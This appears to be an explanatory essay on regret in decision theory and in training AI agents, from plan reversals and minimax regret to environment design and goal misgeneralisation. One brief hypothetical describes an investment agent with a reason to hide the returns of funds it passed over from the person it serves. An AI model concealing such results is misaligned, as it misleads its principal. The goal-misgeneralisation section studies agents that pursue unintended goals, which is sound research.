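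Suppose the price does fall. Selling now means a loss of 7, while holding means a gain of 4 or a loss of 16. If the investor compares only these two actions, her largest possible regret is 11 if she sells and 9 if she holds, so she abandons the plan and holds. If she also counts her chance to sell at the start for no gain or loss, her largest possible regret from holding rises to 16, so she sells as planned. Although the fall in price is new information, in this example she abandons the plan only because she leaves the earlier opportunity out of the comparison.

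### Counting forgone opportunities

In this literature, consequentialism is the view that an agent should consider only what it can still achieve. Halpern and Leung point out that people often don't do this. For example, someone considering a new job may compare it with the jobs a different career would have offered. Halpern and Leung therefore use two menus, one of plans the agent can still carry out and one of plans it measures regret against. The second may include forgone opportunities, which are plans that the agent's earlier actions have ruled out.

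The paper's main example is a student with an exam in two days. If the exam is hard, studying on both days puts her far ahead of her classmates, while not studying at all leaves her far behind. She would enjoy playing on either day. The following utilities fit the paper's conditions.

| Plan | Hard exam | Easy exam | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study both days | 15 | 0 | 10 |
| Play, then study | 6 | 6 | 9 |
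| Play both days | 3 | 10 | 12 |

The student plans to play on the first day and study on the second. By the second day, she can no longer study on both days. If she drops the option of studying on both days from the comparison, her largest regret is 4 for studying now and 3 for playing, so she plays again. If she keeps it in, her largest regrets are still 9 for studying and 12 for playing, so she studies. Procrastination like that in the first case is hard to explain with standard theories when the student has learned nothing new.

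Halpern and Leung prove that an agent minimising regret, weighted or not, never reverses its plan if it learns nothing new and keeps comparing its options with all the original plans, including those it can no longer carry out. Each plan's score then stays the same, so the plan that was best at the start is still the best of those available.

They also show why an agent that ignores forgone opportunities cannot always keep to its plans. Suppose an agent can go left or right, and going left leads to a choice between two actions. Action A yields 1 in one state and 2 in the other, while action B yields 2.1 and 1 in those states. If going right would have yielded 3 and 0, the plan with the smallest maximum regret is to go left and take B. If going right would have yielded 0 and 3, that plan is to go left and take A. Once the agent has gone left, the two problems are identical if it ignores what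 going right would have yielded, so it will make the same choice in both and break its plan in one of them.

A forgone first step may not have a definite result, because the result depends on what the agent would have done next. Halpern and Leung avoid this by listing complete plans, including some that the agent might not have carried out. In *Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2005), Krähmer and Stone count only what the agent would actually have done. In one of their examples, someone who has become a consultant compares herself with the lawyer she might have been. If she believes she would have worked hard as a lawyer, she has more reason to work hard as a consultant, because failure would compare worse with what she gave up. If she believes she would have been lazy, she has less reason. Either belief can be consistent with how she would really behave, so the theory may not determine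 what she does.

### When the agent learns something

New information can still cause reversals even when forgone opportunities stay in the comparison. In another of Halpern and Leung's examples, the exam can also be short or long, and the student has already decided to play on the first day. The table shows her regrets.

| Plan | Hard and short | Hard and long | Easy and short | Easy and long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
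| Play, then study | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Play both days | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

She uses the weighted rule described earlier, with two probability distributions. The first, with a weight of 1, makes a hard, short exam certain. The second, with a weight of 0.6, makes the other three kinds of exam equally likely. The largest weighted regret is 1 for studying on the second day and 1.2 for playing, so she plans to study.

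Before the second day, she learns whether the exam is hard. If it is, the second distribution's weight falls to 0.2 because it gave a hard exam a probability of only one third. The weighted regret is then 1 for studying and 0.6 for playing. If the exam is easy, only the second distribution remains, and the regrets are 2.5 for studying and 1.5 for playing. She therefore plays in either case, although she can foresee this when she plans to study.

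The reversal happens because the worst distribution for a plan can change with the news. To prevent this, Halpern and Leung require that the agent be able to calculate a plan's regret today from its regrets after each possible piece of news. For each distribution, the agent averages the later regrets using that distribution's probabilities for the news, then multiplies by the distribution's weight. The largest result must equal the plan's regret today. In the example, the calculation gives 1.2 for studying and 0.72 for playing, but their regrets today are 1 and 1.2.

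A related condition, called rectangularity, roughly requires the agent to consider every distribution it can build by taking the probabilities of the news from one distribution in its set and the beliefs after each piece of news from others. A single distribution always satisfies this, but Halpern and Leung acknowledge that sets of several distributions often don't.

### What a minimax-regret rule implies after the data

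An agent that minimises expected regret under a single probability distribution has no reason to abandon its plan. After it updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule, the action it planned for the data it has seen is still the best one. Otherwise, replacing that action would have improved the original plan.

Plain minimax regret has no natural updated form, as Lim and Park explain. The agent has no probabilities to update. One could treat the agent as considering every possible distribution over the states and update them all, but if the data are possible in every state, the updated set still contains every distribution, so the agent would learn nothing.

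Lim and Park instead use the least favourable prior, the state probabilities that maximise the agent's expected regret. A minimax-regret rule is also the best rule for an expected-utility agent that holds this prior. By the argument just given for Bayesian agents, each action the rule prescribes must be best under the prior updated on the data. The updated prior shows what someone would have to believe to agree with the action, though the agent itself does not believe it. As a diagnostic, Lim and Park ask whether a reasonable person could hold that belief after seeing the data.

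They apply this to a trial described by Stoye, in which a coin toss assigns each patient to one of two treatments. The old treatment succeeds for 550 of 1,000 patients and the new one for 99 of 100, a difference of 44 percentage points with a standard error of about 2.

The minimax-regret rule chooses the old treatment. In effect, it counts each success with the new treatment and each failure with the old one as a vote for the new treatment. The new treatment gets 99 + 450 = 549 votes out of 1,100, one short of a tie. Lim and Park prove that under every least favourable prior in this problem, the true success rates are certain to differ by a fixed amount, here about 2.3 percentage points. Someone who agreed with the rule would therefore have to believe that the rates differ by about 2.3 points after observing a difference of 44 points.

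Fair coin tosses would practically never divide 1,100 patients into groups of 1,000 and 100, so this mistake adds almost nothing to the rule's average regret. But the low average doesn't help a doctor who has these data.

Lim and Park also find milder disagreements in an experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues with 500 men in Saudi Arabia. Half the men learned how many other men support women working outside the home, and all of them could sign their wives up for a job-matching service. In one subgroup, 7 of 30 informed men signed up, compared with 1 of 16 uninformed men. The rule withholds the information from this subgroup, although a one-sided test favours providing it (p = 0.041). This kind of disagreement occurred in 18 subgroups, but in 16 of them the test favoured the information only at the looser 10 per cent level. Many overlapping subgroups were examined, so chance could explain some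 of the apparent benefits. The results show that such conflicts can arise in real data, but not that the information would have helped these men.

### Rules that remain optimal after the data

Lim and Park propose rules that stay optimal once the data arrive. The designer gives each possible set of data z a probability μ(z), and specifies a set of distributions Q(z) that the agent will use after seeing z. This set need not come from Bayes' rule and can be based on a confidence interval. The agent chooses the plan that minimises

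Σ μ(z) × [largest expected regret of the plan's action after z, over the distributions in Q(z)]

Each term depends only on the action for one set of data, so the agent can minimise the terms separately. When the data arrive, it faces a problem it has already solved. In the trial of two treatments, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the new treatment's advantage runs from about 40 to 48 percentage points. The largest regret within that interval is 48 points for the old treatment and zero for the new one, so the agent chooses the new treatment.

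Lim and Park give axioms for this rule and for a version based on the lowest expected utility. The second version has three axioms. Under the first, the agent maximises expected utility when payoffs depend only on the data. Under the second, its ranking of two actions after one set of data doesn't depend on what it would do after another. Under the third, it ranks actions after each set of data by their lowest expected utility over a set of distributions. For the regret version, Lim and Park add two conditions to Stoye's axioms for minimax regret. One similarly separates rankings made after different sets of data, and the other is that the menu must not affect choices whose payoffs depend only on the data.

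These rules lack minimax regret's guarantee across all states, since a state outside the confidence interval no longer limits the agent's choice. They also don't solve the problem of lapsed options. If the data are uninformative and the agent considers every distribution, the regret version is the same as minimax regret, so an agent that drops C still switches from B to A.

### Avoiding news about the unchosen action

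An agent that anticipates regret may try to avoid information, which it could not do in the cases discussed so far. In Krähmer and Stone's model, the agent compares its result with its best estimate of what the unchosen action would have yielded and counts a shortfall more heavily than an equal gain.

Suppose an agent has taken a guaranteed 5 instead of a gamble with an even chance of 0 or 10. If it never learns how the gamble turned out, it compares its 5 with an estimate of 5 and has nothing to regret. If it does learn, it is either ahead or behind by 5. When a shortfall counts double, this comparison averages (5 − 10)/2 = −2.5, which lowers the agent's total score from 5 to 2.5. The agent would therefore turn down an extra payment of less than 1 if accepting it meant learning the result.

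People seem to respond to this kind of feedback. The Dutch Postcode Lottery draws winners by postcode, so people who don't play may learn from their neighbours that they would have won. Krähmer and Stone cite a study by Zeelenberg and Pieters in which anticipated regret predicted who played this lottery but not who played the State Lottery, where non-players don't learn whether they would have won.

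The same aversion can keep an agent from correcting a mistake. In Krähmer and Stone's two-period model, the agent chooses between two options, receives a hint about which was better, and then chooses again. At the end, it learns the payoffs of only the options it chose. If the second choice matters little and regret matters enough, the agent may stay with its first option even when the hint favours the other, because switching would reveal what it missed the first time. This behaviour disappears if the agent will learn both payoffs anyway. If both choices matter equally, the agent may switch to make up for the missed opportunity.

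A designer can remove the incentive to avoid news by measuring regret against what the unchosen action would actually have yielded, rather than against the agent's estimate. In the example, the expected score is then 2.5 whether or not the agent finds out, so it gains nothing by avoiding the news. This does not work if the agent's goal is to spare a person regret, because her feelings depend on what she learns. An investment agent with that goal would have a reason to hide the returns of the funds it turned down, so the designer should require it to report them.

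However, more information about unchosen actions does not always help. In *You don't want to know what you're missing*, Otto and Love (2010) found that showing people the rewards they had forgone at each step made them much worse at maximising long-term gains. They concluded that this information draws attention to options that are better only in the short term. An agent that compares only immediate rewards could also favour such options.

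### What the remedies cost

A designer who keeps a rule that is prone to reversals can commit the agent to a whole plan, have it anticipate its later choices, or have it keep comparing outcomes with those of the original alternatives at later steps. These remedies lead to different choices in the student's first problem.

| Remedy | What the student does | Largest regret against all three plans |
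|---|---|---|
| None | Plays both days | 12 |
| Commit to a plan | Plays, then studies | 9 |
| Foresee later choices | Studies both days | 10 |
| Carry the original menu forward | Plays, then studies | 9 |

Commitment achieves the smallest maximum regret, but finding the best plan can take a lot of computation. If an agent will make ten yes-or-no observations and then choose between two actions, there are 1,024 possible sequences of observations and 2^1024 possible plans. A committed agent also can't take a better option that appears later unless the plan allowed for it, and it must follow the plan even when the data make the prescribed action look absurd, as in the trial of two treatments.

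An agent with foresight, which Hayashi and other economists call sophisticated, starts from the last step and works backwards. It solves each later choice once, so in the same example it would solve 1,024 small problems instead of comparing every plan. But it gives up good plans that it knows it would not carry out. The student knows that she would play on the second day, so she studies from the start. Hayashi's investor knows that she would hold the share after a fall, so she compares selling now with holding to the end. Her largest possible regret is 19 if she sells and 16 if she holds, so she holds and risks a loss of 16, compared with at most 7 under her original plan.

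An agent that foresees its later choices can also end up paying to restrict them. In the three-action table, the agent foresees that it will take A if C lapses. It would pay any fee below 2 to rule out A and ensure that it takes B, because B's largest regret, even with the fee included, would be less than A's 5. At a fee of 1.9, it receives 1.1 or 2.1 instead of A's 6 or 2, so it loses 4.9 in one state and gains 0.1 in the other.

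Carrying the original menu forward requires little extra memory, because the agent needs to remember only the best original outcome in each state. It still has to search the remaining plans, though Halpern and Leung note that dropping plans the agent cannot carry out can make this search easier. Old options can also influence the agent long after they are gone. If the delivery robot is briefly offered an action that doubles the stakes and turns it down, it will keep carrying its cupcakes without checking them, although it would have checked them without the offer.

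Halpern and Leung suggest that an agent could give less weight to opportunities it passed up long ago, but this can bring back reversals. In the three-action table, an agent that gradually reduces the weight on C will stay with B until that weight falls below 0.6, and then switch to A.

Commitment works best for short tasks whose steps the designer can list in advance. Carrying the menu forward works as well as commitment when the agent learns nothing during the task and reliably remembers what it passed up. For long tasks with a lot of new information, foresight may be the only practical option of the three, and the designer should check how much the agent would give up to bind itself. A designer who can defend a single set of probabilities can avoid all these drawbacks by having the agent minimise expected regret, but the agent will then make the same choices as an ordinary expected-utility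 agent.

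## Using regret to plan with and train AI agents

In machine learning, regret usually measures how well a program has learned. A program can do well on this measure even if the value it assigns to an outcome doesn't depend on what other actions would have yielded. Researchers also use minimax regret to choose plans for an agent and the environments it trains in.

### Regret as a measure of learning

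Suppose a learner faces the same menu in each of T rounds. In round t it takes action aₜ and the state turns out to be sₜ. Its external regret is

maxₓ Σ u(x, sₜ) − Σ u(aₜ, sₜ)

where both sums cover all the rounds. The comparator is the single action that would have earned the most if the learner had taken it every time. It is not the best action in each state.

If each state in the three-action table occurs in five of ten rounds, A earns 40 in total, and B and C earn 35 each. A learner that always takes A therefore has zero external regret. But A earns 5 less than C whenever state 2 occurs, so the learner's regrets in the usual sense add up to 25.

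Swap regret compares the learner with altered versions of itself that replace one action with another throughout, such as taking C whenever the learner took B:

max over φ of Σ [u(φ(aₜ), sₜ) − u(aₜ, sₜ)]

Here φ maps each action to a replacement. Suppose the learner takes A in the five rounds with state 1 and B in the five with state 2, and earns 50. Its external regret is −10, because the best single action would have earned 40. Its swap regret is 15, because C would have earned 3 more than B in each of the five rounds where the learner took B.

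Theorists call a learner "no-regret" if its external regret per round approaches zero, whatever the sequence of states. Hedge, a standard method, picks actions at random, with exponentially more weight on those that would have earned more so far. With three actions, utilities between 0 and 1, and 10,000 rounds, its expected external regret is at most about 74, or less than 0.01 per round.

A no-regret learner can aim only to maximize its total payoff, without giving regret any separate weight. If its actions don't affect later states, the best fixed action's total is the same whatever the learner does, so reducing external regret is the same as increasing the learner's own total. Hedge uses the payoffs of unchosen actions, but only as evidence about which action will do well next. Other methods achieve low regret using only the payoffs they receive.

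Poker programs use regret in a similar way. In counterfactual regret minimisation, which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007, a program plays against itself many times. At each decision point, defined by the cards and bets the player can see, it keeps a running total for each action. The total records how much more the program would have won by always taking that action there, weighted by the chance that the cards and the opponent's play lead to that point. In the next game, the program chooses among the actions with positive totals, with probabilities proportional to those totals. If the totals for calling, raising and folding are 30, 10 and −5, it calls three quarters of the time and raises the rest of the time.

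Keeping these totals low at every decision point keeps the player's external regret low over the whole game. In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, if both players' average external regret approaches zero, their average strategies approach an equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy. In 2015, Michael Bowling and colleagues used a variant of the method to essentially solve a two-player form of Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. They used the regret totals to find a good strategy, but the finished program plays to win chips, which a standard utility can describe.

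### Planning with several possible models

A Markov decision process models an agent that moves between situations. In each situation, the agent takes an action, incurs a cost, and moves to a new situation with a probability that depends only on the current situation and the action. A policy specifies what the agent does in every situation. Here, "state" refers to the model itself, with all its costs and probabilities, because that is what the agent is uncertain about. Planners usually use the word for the situations.

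A planner often has to estimate the model from limited data. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020) point out in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* that a model of the average patient may be wrong for a patient with an unknown underlying condition. They therefore start from a set of possible models. A policy's regret in a model is its expected cost there minus the expected cost of that model's best policy. The planner looks for the policy whose largest regret across the models is smallest.

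This definition averages over luck within each model before comparing policies, so the planner doesn't need the joint distribution of outcomes across actions. But because the rule limits only the average shortfall, the agent may still do much worse on a particular occasion than another policy would have done.

If there is only one model, a policy's regret splits neatly into steps. The extra cost of an action is

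[cost now + expected cost of the best policy afterwards] − expected cost of the best policy from here

Rigter and colleagues prove that a policy's regret is the expected sum of these extra costs over all steps. With several models, the planner can't add up the worst extra cost at each step, because the worst model for one step may not be the worst for another.

Suppose an underwater glider has to cross two channels and can take a northern or southern route through each. If the current flows east, the northern route costs 4 more than the southern one. If it flows west, the southern route costs 5 more. The current is the same in both channels, and the glider can't measure it.

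| Routes | Regret if the current flows east | Regret if it flows west | Largest regret | Sum of the worst cases in each channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North, north | 8 | 0 | 8 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| North, south | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 + 5 = 9 |
| South, south | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 + 5 = 10 |

Taking one route of each kind is the best of these plans, since it limits the regret to 5. A planner that adds up the worst cases takes the northern route twice and risks a regret of 8. It rejects the better plan because it calculates that plan's worst regret as 9, which could happen only if the current flowed east in one channel and west in the other.

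If the currents in the two channels were unrelated, adding the worst cases would be correct, and Rigter and colleagues give an exact, efficient algorithm for such problems. When the uncertainties are linked, an exact solution is usually infeasible. The best policy may also depend on the agent's whole history, because earlier outcomes can reveal which model is true.

Their approximation divides the task into blocks of n steps and assumes that the model can change only between blocks. With n = 1, the planner adds up the worst case for each step separately. In the glider example, a two-step block covers both channels and gives the correct answer. Doubling the block length never raises the planner's estimate of the smallest achievable maximum regret, but the computation can grow exponentially with the size of each block's problem. An older approximation by Asrar Ahmed and colleagues compares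 each action only with the one that has the best immediate result. It often did poorly in the tests because an action with a good immediate result can lead to worse results later.

In one set of tests, Rigter and colleagues compared planners on 250 randomly generated medical problems, each with 20 levels of health, three treatments, a course of several days and 15 models of how a patient might respond. They scored each planner's largest regret as a fraction of the worst planner's. Average scores ranged from 0.497 to 0.91. The planner with the lowest score took about 78 seconds per problem, while another scored 0.529 in under 5 seconds. On 100 new models of patient response, the faster planner did better, with 0.574 against 0.625. Solving the problem more precisely for the original models therefore did not guarantee a better result on new ones. Anderson and Zachary warned that results in one-off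 planning can similarly depend on the choice of scenarios.

The problem is easier when the effects of the agent's actions are known and only the reward is uncertain. A policy then determines how often the agent takes each action in each situation, and its expected reward is the sum of the unknown rewards weighted by these frequencies. Kevin Regan and Craig Boutilier developed methods for this case between 2009 and 2011. Their planner finds the best policy against a short list of possible rewards and rival policies, then searches for a reward and rival policy that would give this policy more regret. It adds that pair to the list and repeats until the search finds no such pair. The planner can also use regret to choose what to ask a person about her preferences, and stop asking once the largest remaining regret is small enough.

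### Choosing training environments

A designer can use minimax regret in training without making regret part of the agent's goal. In unsupervised environment design, an adversary looks for environments where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains in them to earn as much ordinary reward as it can. Domain randomisation, the usual way to train an agent for varied conditions, instead draws environments at random from a fixed distribution.

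An adversary that instead minimised the agent's reward could propose mazes with no route to the goal, where the agent would earn nothing and learn nothing. Such mazes have zero regret because no policy could do better, so an adversary that maximises regret isn't rewarded for proposing them. It is rewarded for proposing mazes that some policy can solve but the agent can't yet.

The best policy's reward is usually unknown, so the adversary must estimate regret. PAIRED, a method that Michael Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a second agent in the same environments and estimates regret as that agent's reward minus the first agent's. If the second agent is also bad at a maze, the estimate is too low.

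Later methods store environments and estimate the agent's regret in each one as the highest reward it has ever earned there minus its current average. If the agent once earned 0.9 in a maze and now averages 0.2, the estimated regret is 0.7, so the maze stays in the store. But if the agent has never solved the maze, the estimate is zero, the same as for a maze with no solution. These methods can therefore fail to select the environments from which the agent has most to learn.

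### Training an agent to pursue the intended goal

An agent can learn the wrong goal if the right and wrong goals nearly always lead to the same behaviour in training. Suppose a simulated mouse is rewarded for finding cheese, which is usually in the top left corner of a maze. The mouse may learn to go to that corner whether or not the cheese is there. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent remains competent in new conditions but pursues a goal its designer did not intend. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues studied whether training on high-regret environments prevents it.

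Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1 per cent of the training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the highest average reward may produce such a mouse. If the cheese is away from the corner in 90 per cent of later mazes, the mouse could lose up to 0.9 on average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the share of revealing environments in training is at most the error allowed in training.

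They also prove that it can't happen if training comes close enough to minimax regret. The mouse sees the whole maze, so some policy does as well as possible in every maze and has no regret. A policy within 0.01 of the lowest possible maximum regret therefore has a regret of at most 0.01 in every maze. Its average regret is also at most 0.01, however common each kind of maze is. Conversely, any policy whose average regret is at most 0.01 for every mixture of mazes must be within 0.01 of minimax regret.

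This result depends on minimising the maximum regret. Minimising average regret over the fixed training distribution would not help, because it is the same as maximising average reward. The result also doesn't give a reason to prefer minimising regret to maximising expected utility, since a policy with no regret in any maze also has the highest expected reward under every distribution of mazes. The adversary keeps training from neglecting the rare mazes in which the two goals require different behaviour.

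Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three kinds of simulated maze. During training, the cheese was usually in the corner in the first kind and on a dish in the second. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests. Most training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, but the test mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that had learned to value keys for themselves would waste time collecting too many. The researchers varied the share of revealing mazes in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also tried zero and 100 per cent.

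Domain randomisation taught the wrong goal in the corner and chest mazes until about 10 per cent of training mazes were revealing. In the dish mazes, 1 per cent was enough. All the regret-based methods taught the right goal in the corner mazes at 1 per cent, and some did so at lower shares. The most successful made new mazes by altering existing ones and calculated the highest possible reward exactly. It taught the right goal in all three kinds of maze at every share above zero, including 1 in 100,000.

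That calculation is possible because a simple algorithm can solve these mazes, which is rarely true of the tasks designers want to train agents for. When the same method had to estimate regret from the agent's record, it did worse than domain randomisation in the chest mazes. Chests were scarce in the revealing mazes, so the agent seldom earned a high reward there by chance, and the adversary underestimated how much better the agent could do. Every regret-based method that relied on estimates also failed when revealing mazes were rare enough. With no revealing mazes in training, the method that altered mazes could still succeed, but only if its alterations could create them.

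The experiments are good evidence that regret can direct training towards rare and important cases, at least in small mazes. They also depend on the reward being correct in those cases. If a designer's reward function fails in unusual environments, an adversary that selects those environments will train the agent on incorrect rewards.

### When training stalls

Agents often can't observe everything that matters, which may make some regret unavoidable. Suppose a mouse must choose between two identical doors with cheese behind only one, and gets a reward of 1 if it picks the right door. Choosing at random minimizes its worst-case expected regret, but that regret is still 0.5 wherever the cheese is, and training can't reduce it further.

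Suppose there is also an ordinary maze in which the mouse could earn 1 but earns only 0.6. Its regret there is 0.4, less than its regret at the doors, so the adversary keeps proposing the doors. Improving in the ordinary maze would not reduce the largest regret, so a mouse that never improves there can still satisfy the rule. In this partially observed case, Abdel Sadek and colleagues' guarantee weakens by the difference between the lowest achievable maximum regret and the lowest achievable regret in the environments the agent will face. If the mouse will face only the ordinary maze, this difference is 0.5, so the guarantee allows its loss of 0.4.

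In 2024, Michael Beukman and colleagues proposed a refinement that tackles the largest regret first. Once the agent has reduced it as far as possible, training preserves the agent's behaviour in the environments where that regret occurs and moves on to the largest remaining one. In the example, the mouse would keep choosing between the doors at random while it learned to solve the maze. This removes the stall in principle, but the method still depends on detecting when a regret can't be reduced. When regret is estimated, it may be hard to distinguish a maze where further learning is impossible from one where the agent could still learn but has stopped making progress.

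### Measuring regret in language models

A language model can also be a learner in a repeated game. In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024), Chanwoo Park and colleagues studied whether language models keep their external regret low in repeated choices and games. The models often did, but advanced models such as GPT-4 failed to do so in some simple problems.

Low external regret doesn't mean that a model plays well against an opponent that reacts to it, because the measure treats the opponent's moves as fixed. Consider ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. The opponent cooperates in the first round and then copies the player's previous move. A player that always defects earns 14 points and has no external regret, because cooperating against the same sequence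 of moves would have earned only 3. A player that always cooperates earns 30 but has an external regret of 20, because defecting against ten cooperative moves would have earned 50, even though the opponent would have stopped cooperating after the first defection.

Another way to study language models is to fit a theory of choice to their decisions about lotteries. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people choices between pairs of lotteries, such as a 33 per cent chance of 100 and a 34 per cent chance of 96. They varied the order of the lotteries, whether the amounts were gains or losses, and the kind of explanation they requested from the models. They stated the probabilities in some questions and listed past payoffs in others.

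The models fell into two groups, reasoning and conversational. Among the best-known commercial models, those trained for reasoning chose much like an agent that maximises expected payoff, with correlations between 0.86 and 1. The correlation was below 0.5 for conversational models and 0.14 for people. People's correlation was probably low because Ge and colleagues modelled the questions on problems where people are known to depart from expected payoff. Comparisons of related open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for much of the difference between the two groups of models.

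Ge and colleagues also fitted a version of regret theory, in which the weight on a difference d in payoff is

Q(d) = d + κ × sign(d) × |d|^α

Here κ sets the strength of the regret term and α its curvature. The regret model fitted worse than prospect theory. When the questions stated the probabilities, the regret model's predictions correlated at 0.61 with the choices of GPT-5.1, a reasoning model, compared with 1.00 for prospect theory. For people, the correlations were −0.24 for the regret model and 0.79 for prospect theory.

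These results are weak evidence against regret theory. If κ is zero, Q is a straight line and regret theory ranks lotteries by expected payoff. The reasoning models' choices were close to that ranking, so a correctly specified regret model should fit them well too. The study's regret model did not, which suggests a problem with how the study matched the lotteries' outcomes or searched for the best parameters.

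The questions were also poorly suited to detecting regret because they listed each lottery's payoffs separately, without specifying how the two lotteries' results were related. A researcher could test whether a model weighs forgone outcomes by offering it the same two lotteries twice, once with separate draws and once with a single draw that settles both. As with Kahneman and Tversky's lotteries, a regret-averse agent may change its choice, but an expected-utility agent won't. Even a consistent change would not show how the model reached its decision, since it might be repeating a pattern from human writing about regret.

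Ge and colleagues treat their fitted parameters as summaries of behaviour, not as a definitive account of what produces it. Under one version of prospect theory, the people in their study are extremely averse to risk, with a curvature of 0.04, where 1 is neutral. Under another, they are close to neutral, with a curvature of 0.87, and their behaviour is explained by near-random choices about losses. Both versions have the same average squared error, 0.004, on the questions with stated probabilities. An agent given either set of parameters could reproduce these choices about equally well, but the two agents might behave very differently if the stakes or probabilities changed.
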